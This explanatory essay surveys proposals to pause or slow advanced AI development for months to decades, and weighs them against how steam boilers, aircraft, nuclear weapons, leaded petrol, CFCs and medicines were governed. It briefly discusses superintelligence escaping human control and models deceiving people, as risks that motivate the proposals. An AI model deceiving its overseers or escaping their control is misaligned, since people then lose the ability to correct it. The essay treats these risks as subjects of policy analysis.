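# Decades of study before advanced AI is deployed, and how other powerful technologies were governed

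## What the claim says and how long a wait is proposed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing programs, translating texts or planning experiments. Some researchers and campaigners hold that people should study advanced AI for many years, perhaps decades, before anyone builds or uses it. They often point to how earlier technologies were handled. A drug company must run trials before it sells a medicine, a utility needs a licence before it runs a nuclear reactor, and biologists have agreed not to do some genetic experiments, whereas AI companies release stronger models every few months. Critics doubt that people would learn much from a long wait, and many expect it would give the lead to whichever country refused to take part.

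*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the plainest proposals for a long wait. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, drafted a treaty under which the United States, China and other states would postpone the most powerful systems until developers have adequate safeguards. They put the wait at "potentially decades". Most others who want AI to slow down ask for much less time, and some don't specify a length.

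### The terms

"Advanced AI" has no agreed threshold. Scher and colleagues use the phrase for AI much more powerful than today's, so its meaning shifts as AI improves. A system that would have counted as advanced in 2023 is an ordinary product now. Most proposals concern something narrower, superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than that and matches people across all cognitive work. Scher and colleagues would stop before AGI as well, because a system able to do AI research on its own might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

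People use "superintelligence" in different senses. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, describes it as swarms of autonomous AI systems that no human can control. His definition assumes most of the case for a ban, but it leaves open whether systems that capable must escape control.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a research problem because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and no engineer can set a goal by editing them by hand. Developers can retrain a weak system when they notice a bad result, but the people who want long study fear that a superintelligence could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct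 the mistake.

Deployment means putting a system to use outside the team that tests it, whether among the public or among other staff of the company that built it (internal deployment). A study period is time set aside to learn a technology's hazards and safeguards before anyone builds it or uses it at full power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop stronger AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). A study period is an exercise of capability restraint, and it helps only if people spend the time on safety progress and risk evaluation.

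Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation non-profit METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. However, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

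### Delaying development, delaying release and slowing down

People who call for a "wait" on AI may mean different things. A government or company can delay development, so that nobody trains the system yet. It can delay release, so that the system exists but stays with its makers until they, or a regulator, are satisfied. Or it can slow both, so that stronger systems still arrive, but at longer intervals.

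Under premarket approval, a maker may not sell a drug until a regulator accepts the maker's evidence that it is safe. By then the drug already exists, and doctors have given it to volunteers. Those who want decades of study for superintelligence want the wait to come before anyone builds it. A MIRI-style treaty rests on the idea, set out in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that a superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth threatens people everywhere. During the wait, scientists would have to rely on weaker systems and theory. "Decades of study before deployment" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the proposal, and the parallel with drug trials is looser than it first appears.

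The effect of a delay also depends heavily on which activity stops. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the consequences with a model from his forecasting non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In his median result, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued delayed dangerous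 capabilities by only two or three days.

Those are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Part of the gap arises because the 14 days recur with each new model, while the six weeks come once. Still, headlines about a company "pausing" need careful reading, because six weeks without a training run and six weeks without using AI to build AI cause very different amounts of delay.

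Slowing AI development also has critics among people who favor caution. Miotti writes that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is true only if no achievable delay would give researchers enough time to solve alignment, or if nobody used the time to try. Otherwise, slowing down would reduce the danger, though perhaps by less than its supporters hope.

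### From six months to decades

The first request to draw wide notice was for a short pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols, so that systems built to them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk.

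The companies kept training larger models without pausing, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk built his own AI company, xAI, and Scher and colleagues report that he has attributed his part in the race to a belief that it would happen even without him.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason to think the pause would have achieved little anyway. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a serious point about timing, because researchers have nothing to study if the study period comes too early. It has less force against what the signatories planned to do with the six months, because writing audit rules or setting up a regulator doesn't require a powerful model to experiment on.

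The same institute's next big appeal set no time limit. The Statement on Superintelligence is one sentence long, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first supporters. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The organisers' own polling, relayed in the post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, found 64% in agreement and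 5% in favour of the status quo. That margin is wide, even if a campaign's poll on its own wording should be discounted somewhat.

Between the two appeals, in 2024, ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that begins with laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published their treaty, which is based on limiting the computing power used for training. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, spoke in Axios' *First look* of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, stress that the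 economy would still grow very fast during this "cautious decade". Amodei's September essay, in which he asked the industry to slow down without stopping, is the most modest of the later proposals.

| Proposal | Date | What would wait | How long, or until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
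| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | 2024 | Development of superintelligence | 20 years |
| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in; no date |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until safeguards exist; "potentially decades" |
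| *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project) | July 2026 | Superintelligence, approached more slowly | 2040 instead of 2030 |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei) | September 2026 | Models with critical levels of capability | "An extra year or two" |

Only two of the six mention a wait of decades, and one of those gives it only as a possibility. Politicians who support a delay tend to be even vaguer. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports reactions to a warning from Meta's AI chief that superintelligence "is arriving". In it, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calls for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but doesn't say how long either should last.

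Whether the wait has a fixed term or a condition matters more than the number of years. A fixed term ends on its date even if nobody has learned anything. It is easy to write into law and to check, but the number needs a justification, and people will suspect that it is arbitrary. A condition ends the wait only when the necessary knowledge has been gained. That could take three years or never happen, and somebody has to judge when the condition is met. The Statement's signatories do not name a judge. Their second requirement is public buy-in, which laboratory work cannot deliver, so the prohibition could remain even after scientists had finished their work. Scher and colleagues combine the two forms by making safeguards the condition and offering "decades" as their guess at how long it will take to meet.

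The length of any wait also depends on when the technology would otherwise arrive. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years if it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If Naam is right that real-world ability lags well behind the benchmarks, the delay may be shorter. Evidence from inside one company, however, suggests that progress is speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's data for more than two months. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the middle figure is right, a company that halved its speed would only return to its pace of a year or two earlier. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most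 of the key evidence from the public version.

### The argument as five premises

Stated in full, the case for long study before deployment needs all of the following:

1. People studied other dangerous technologies at length before they used them.
2. AI is at least as hazardous as those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. Study beforehand would produce the knowledge that safe use requires.
4. What society gains from the study is worth more than what it loses through the delay.
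5. Companies and countries can agree to wait, and can hold one another to it.

Whether premises 3, 4 and 5 are true depends on the length of the wait. Someone can accept them for a wait of one year and reject them for a wait of twenty, which is roughly Amodei's position. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", which denies both premise 5 and premise 4. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits (above all in medicine) are very large, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful outcome more than he argues for it.

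Lifland's dispute with Amodei stems from premise 3. He does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and he concludes that "many years of slowdown are required". The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown probably needs an international deal. Even a short slowdown may last longer than one country's lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

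Another doubt about premise 3 is that the decisive questions may have no answer in advance. Geoffrey Irving (2026) makes this claim in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, where he also puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If he is right about the questions, a fixed study period would end with them still open, and a prohibition that waits for scientific consensus might never end.

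Advocates of a long wait concede a good deal on the last two premises. Scher and colleagues list their treaty's drawbacks: some useful AI would not be built, authoritarian abuse would have some openings, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and investors would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. They also grant that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that will probably not listen. That is a fair defence of publishing a plan, but it does not prove premise 5.

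Premise 2 rests largely on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are judgements that differ widely between experts, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check them against.

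Premise 1 is the historical one, and its supporters do not always have the same history in mind. A footnote in the 2023 letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that pass to descendants), gain-of-function research (which gives organisms such as viruses new or stronger abilities) and eugenics. Society held back in those cases, and none of them is an example of long study followed by safe use. Scher and colleagues mention the nuclear industry to show how little risk is tolerated there. Its engineers take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk of extinction and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. Scher and colleagues also say that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but they defend this one because they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous. That argument does not need premise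 1. If people mostly used dangerous technologies first and studied them afterwards, Scher and colleagues could keep their conclusion, but anyone who says that AI should simply get the care that medicines and reactors got would lose their main support.

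## Technologies that were used first and made safe later

For each of the five technologies below, this section compares when somebody first showed that it worked, when large numbers of people began to use it, and when rules first brought its main hazard under control. In most cases, the rules arrived decades after wide use began. If, as the historical premise holds, societies usually studied dangerous technologies at length before using them, the rules should have arrived before wide use or soon after it.

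| Technology | First demonstration | First wide use | First effective safety regime | Demonstration to wide use | Wide use to safety regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | About 1802 (high-pressure engine) | About 1825 | 1852 (federal testing and licensing) | About 23 years | About 27 years |
| Aircraft (US rules) | 1903 | 1914 in war; 1926 for US airlines | 1927 (first certified design) | 11 or 23 years | 13 years or 1 year |
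| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 | 1963 (partial test ban, for fallout only) | 3 weeks | 18 years |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1921 | 1924 | 1986 (end of the main phase-out) | 3 years | 62 years |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1928 | About 1935 | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 7 years | 52 years |

Several of these dates are judgement calls, especially those for "wide use", and the aircraft row changes completely depending on whether military flying counts. The five cases are also famous, some because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often people use a technology first and study it later. They do show that long study beforehand was not the general custom. Medicines and nuclear power, however, required official approval before sale or operation.

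Engine builders and aircraft designers spent the years between demonstration and wide use trying to make the machines work well enough to sell, so those years were not study periods either.

### Steam boilers

High-pressure steam engines suited the rivers of the American West, where fuel was plentiful and skilled labour scarce, and boat owners installed them knowing little about why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives estimates of travel by passengers and crew of about 50 million person-miles in 1825 and nearly 1.8 billion in 1851. It also cites an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

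Useful advice on boiler safety existed early. In 1817, after a fatal boiler explosion, a committee of the British Parliament recommended inspection, testing and safety valves, according to Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*. After a boiler explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, members of Congress discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they had almost no information about boilers and little time left in the session, and the proposal failed.

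Serious study began only after another disaster, the 1830 explosion of the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis, which killed about 60 people. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate why boilers exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 its team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water inside a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

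Few boatmen read the results, because the Institute published them only in its own journal and in 500 printed copies of the report. An 1838 law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and paid them only through a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. In 1852 Congress passed a stronger law, which required inspectors to fill each boiler with water every year and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. This exposed weak metal without an explosion. Inspectors could also license engineers and order changes, and every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

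Multiplying the accident rates in Langlois and colleagues by the traffic gives about 16 steamboat explosions and 238 deaths in 1852, then 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. However, the explosion rate per mile had already fallen fourteenfold between 1825 and 1851, while yearly deaths rose from about 30 to 150 because many more people were travelling. One reason the rate fell was a new pump that ran independently of the paddles. On older boats, the paddle shaft drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the water level sank whenever the boat stopped at a dock with its fires burning, and the exposed metal weakened.

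If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 22 explosions in 1853 and 10 in 1860, by the authors' projection. The actual numbers were 5 and 6. So the law seems to have saved many lives at first and fewer later, although a single break in a short series isn't enough to rule out other causes. The authors suspect that federally funded research improved safety more than inspection did. If they are right, this is decent evidence that study is valuable, but the boats kept running while the research was done.

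The 1852 rules also left large gaps. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Factory boilers remained outside the federal system. One had exploded in Hague Street, Manhattan, in 1850 and killed more than 60 people, but regulators did not begin to adopt rules based on an engineering code for another 65 years, according to *George Herman Babcock*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME drew up that code after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. Some boiler makers opposed the pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The code was first published in 1915, and ASME reports that 49 of the 50 American states have since written parts of it into law.

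### Aircraft

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. European armies were using aircraft in large numbers within eleven years, though no civil authority had certified any of the designs. Until 1926, almost anybody in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it.

Passenger airlines are the best evidence in this group that rules can keep up with a technology. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Three days later, Western Air Express began carrying passengers between Los Angeles and Salt Lake City, one of the first regular services in the country (RealClearHistory, *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96*, 2020). Aviation companies had asked for the law because they believed that the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012). Customers were afraid of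 flying, so the companies needed safety in order to grow. Boat owners in the 1830s had felt much less of that pressure because travellers had few faster alternatives.

The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The regulations that followed on 31 December set out how a maker could get a type certificate, which approves a design and covers every identical copy, as *First Type Certificate* explains. Certification did not hold the industry up for long. Officials issued the first certificate in March 1927, for a three-seat open biplane. They had approved 9 designs by mid-1927 and 287 by January 1930, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*, a profile of the first head of the Commerce Department's aviation branch.

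The first regulations could cover only the dangers that engineers already understood, and investigators found many of the others by examining wreckage after crashes. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, was certified and entered service in 1952. In early 1954, two broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. British investigators recovered pieces from the seabed. They also put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin wall tore. The cause was metal fatigue. De Havilland had tested a cabin section for fatigue before the aircraft entered service, but it had first subjected the same section to very high pressure, which strengthened the metal around the windows and made the cabin seem more resistant to fatigue than it was. Manufacturers and regulators afterwards changed how they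 designed and tested pressurised cabins.

Air traffic rules have a similar history. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in airspace that no controller was monitoring, and all 128 people aboard died. Congress created the FAA two years later, partly in response.

Crash investigations work well because they examine a specific failure. The aircraft failed on a known day, the wreckage survives, and hundreds of others of the same design can be grounded or modified before they fail too. Airlines also learn from each other's losses, so grounding a type after one accident can protect passengers on other airlines, though it comes too late for the people in the first aircraft.

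### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, contains the clearest example in this history of people checking a catastrophic danger before taking the risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the phrase "the ultimate catastrophe", usually attributed to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project.

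Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would reach neither the temperature nor the pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei react, so, according to Physics Today, the physicists could not rule out ignition. They tested the bomb on 16 July 1945. James Conant, one of the programme's administrators, later wrote that the enormous flash made him think for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

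Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument only in 1946. Fusing nitrogen would add energy to the hot air while fast electrons radiated energy away, so the reaction could sustain itself only if the rate of gain exceeded the rate of loss. Since they lacked measurements, they chose numbers that exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each reaction would release the most energy it plausibly could. The losses were still larger at every temperature they considered. But they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they asked for more work on it. Bethe (1946) addressed the public's worries about air and sea water in an article that March.

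This was sound reasoning about a danger that nobody could test safely. It worked because the physicists had one well-defined question, and known physics let them put an upper limit on the answer even where data were missing. But the written report came a year too late to inform the decision, and the people at risk had no say in it. Similar experts were wrong in 1954, when American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

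Only 21 days passed between the first test of an atomic bomb and the bombing of Hiroshima. The United States was at war and had built the bomb to use it, so it did not set aside time to study fallout or radiation sickness first. Doctors learned about both largely from the victims. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, which removed most of the fallout, though France and China tested there for years afterwards. The treaty did not make the weapons safe, and efforts to bring them under international control are less complete.

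### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is the closest of the five cases to what the 2023 pause letter asked for. The industry stopped selling it, and a panel of outside scientists investigated but reached the wrong conclusion.

On 9 December 1921, researchers led by Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the uneven burning that limited an engine's power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Before sales began, the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a serious menace to health. Midgley replied that his colleagues had considered the matter seriously but had no experimental data (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, less than fourteen months after the discovery.

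In October 1924, men making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Others had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The makers suspended sales everywhere on 5 May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons. The Surgeon General appointed seven medical and scientific experts and asked them to report by the new year if possible.

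Doctors examined men who worked with leaded petrol in garages and filling stations. Many had "stippled" red blood cells, a sign of lead in the body, but most seemed healthy. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, the doctors did not yet have a test for lead in the blood and did not take the stippling as a warning. In January 1926, a little over eight months after sales stopped, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its use. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

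The experts acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and wrote that longer experience might show that storing even a little lead in the body caused chronic disease. They wanted the investigation to continue as use spread, but the government didn't follow up, and independent research stalled for about forty years.

Lead poisoning at low doses builds up over years, so a few months of examinations could find only its quickest effects. The committee also studied adults at work, but the worst damage was to children. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman published a study linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests and worse behaviour in class. The children did not look ill, and he needed large groups and careful measurement to detect the effect. Five more years of examining garage workers in the 1920s might well have missed it.

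The makers also supplied much of the evidence. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, the committee relied on a test by the Ethyl Corporation, the companies' joint venture, in which about 70% of the lead supposedly stayed in the engine. Independent scientists who sampled city air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had expected. In an earlier study, the US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust under a contract that let General Motors control what was published and when. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and prevented lead dust from building up.

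After 1926, most research on the health effects of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a university professor who was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold, and doctors used his figures for diagnosis until 1980. When the U.S. Public Health Service later reviewed a proposal to allow more lead in petrol, the industry prepared the review's chapter on health, according to its contents page.

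Kovarik writes as a critic of the companies, and his strongest charge is that their executives lied when they said that nothing else could stop engine knock. The companies' own memos support him, because they show that Midgley and his colleagues had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel for years. His account of the government's conference in May 1925 is less complete. He relays a newspaper report that the meeting ended after one day, instead of four or five, because the organisers decided that rival additives were outside its scope. The transcript, archived with the report of Howell and colleagues, shows that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and one of the fuel's fiercest opponents, asked to finish that evening because he and his colleagues had come at their own expense. The two explanations are compatible. The companies had salaried staff to make their case, while their critics gave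 up a day's work to attend.

The burden of proof mattered at least as much as the data. The committee asked whether there were grounds for a ban, so missing evidence favoured the fuel. If the makers had been required to show that spreading a known poison through every city was safe, the same limited findings would have kept the fuel off the market. Henderson told the conference that the law already gave officials full authority over food, but the Surgeon General could neither forbid the fuel nor spend public money investigating it without an act of Congress.

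Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to date the Earth, reopened the question in 1965. His samples kept picking up lead from the laboratory air, and he concluded that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times as much lead as it naturally would. He lost research funding over it. American regulators began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and had almost finished by 1986. Europe followed by 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

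### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley's next major invention was meant to make people safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used toxic gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed families in their homes. In 1928 his team made the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) intended for cooling. At a meeting of chemists in 1930 he inhaled the gas and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither toxic nor flammable. By about 1935 manufacturers had sold millions of refrigerators that used it, and aerosol cans and plastic foams later added greatly to demand.

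Those tests were done honestly, and the results were correct. The hazard came from the same stability that made CFCs harmless in a kitchen. Because almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chemists in 1930 had no reason to look there, so a ten-year study period would probably have produced excellent toxicology without revealing the threat to ozone.

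In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* explaining how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, before anyone had observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but world production recovered in the following decade as other uses grew. In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The 1974 theory had not predicted such a sudden loss because it left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds above the pole.

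Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after scientists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. They acted before the science was settled, while aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would confirm what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They first agreed only to halve CFC production, then tightened this to a phase-out in the 1990s as the evidence grew and substitutes became available. CFCs last so long in the air that scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until about the 2060s.

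### When learning from accidents works

Leaded petrol did harm in two ways that can be compared directly. At Bayway it drove men mad within days, all in the same building. Newspapers reported it within the week, a prosecutor opened an investigation, and the state closed the unit in early November 1924. The same additive also reached nearly everyone in the country through exhaust fumes, in doses too small to make most of them visibly ill, and stopping that took about sixty years. The companies and officials were largely the same in both cases, but parents could not trace a child's poor school results to any particular exposure to the fumes.

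So trial and error works only if the harm is visible, local and survivable. Somebody has to notice the harm and be able to trace its cause. The loss has to fall on one boat or one aircraft while the owners of the rest still have time to change them. And society as a whole has to survive, so that people are left to correct the mistake. Boilers and aircraft met all three conditions. Even so, American steamboats went about 27 years without effective rules, and factory boilers went far longer, because the people who had to pay for safety resisted it and much of what was known never reached the people who needed it.

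Critics of a long wait for AI can fairly point out that engineers learned a great deal only through use. No committee in 1903 could have written the rules on metal fatigue in jet airliners. An advocate of waiting can reply that the passengers on the first Comets did not volunteer to be test subjects, and that people cannot learn from a failure that leaves nobody to correct it. Igniting the atmosphere would have been such a failure, and the physicists had only calculation to rely on. The reply is strong if a technology really can fail in that way.

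Slow and diffuse harm needs a different remedy, in which someone with no stake in the product keeps measuring after sales begin. The British station in Antarctica had been recording ozone since the late 1950s, when few people thought the ozone layer was in danger. Without those early readings, the scientists of 1985 would have had no normal level to compare theirs with. In 1926 the lead committee asked for similar monitoring of drivers and garage workers, but nobody funded it.

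## Technologies that had to be shown safe before use

Under premarket approval, a lack of safety evidence counts against a product. The opposite presumption kept leaded petrol on sale in 1926. Medicines and nuclear reactors have been subject to premarket approval since the mid-twentieth century, and California applies a version of it to driverless cars. Several prominent scientists and executives now want something similar for AI.

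### How premarket approval works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States.) The regulator needs both powers, because a company that only has to publish its test results can still release a product that did badly, and a regulator that can't require tests has little basis for refusing a product.

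Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers together change what firms do long before the regulator makes a decision. The regulator usually has a higher bar than the firm's own managers, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. The firm also expects to return with other products, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with its examiners.

Regulation of a drug begins well before it is sold. A company tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals, then has to register it with the FDA before giving it to people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, mostly in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in patients, and at what dose. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then sends the FDA its results and manufacturing plans, and the FDA approves the drug,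 refuses it or asks for more evidence.

Regulators approve cancer drugs that poison healthy cells because the drugs do more good than harm to a particular group of patients. A drug company therefore has to show a benefit as well as a tolerable risk. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that AI policy neglects the question of benefit, because officials worry about how a system might fail but seldom ask for evidence that it does what its seller promises.

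After approval the regulator can order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. In practice its influence drops sharply once a product is on sale, according to the AI Now Institute. For example, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and some 80 million people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004. The withdrawal followed a trial in which long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo.

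### Medicines

Disasters led to the American rules on drug safety. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without testing it on animals. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

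The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell it. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later.

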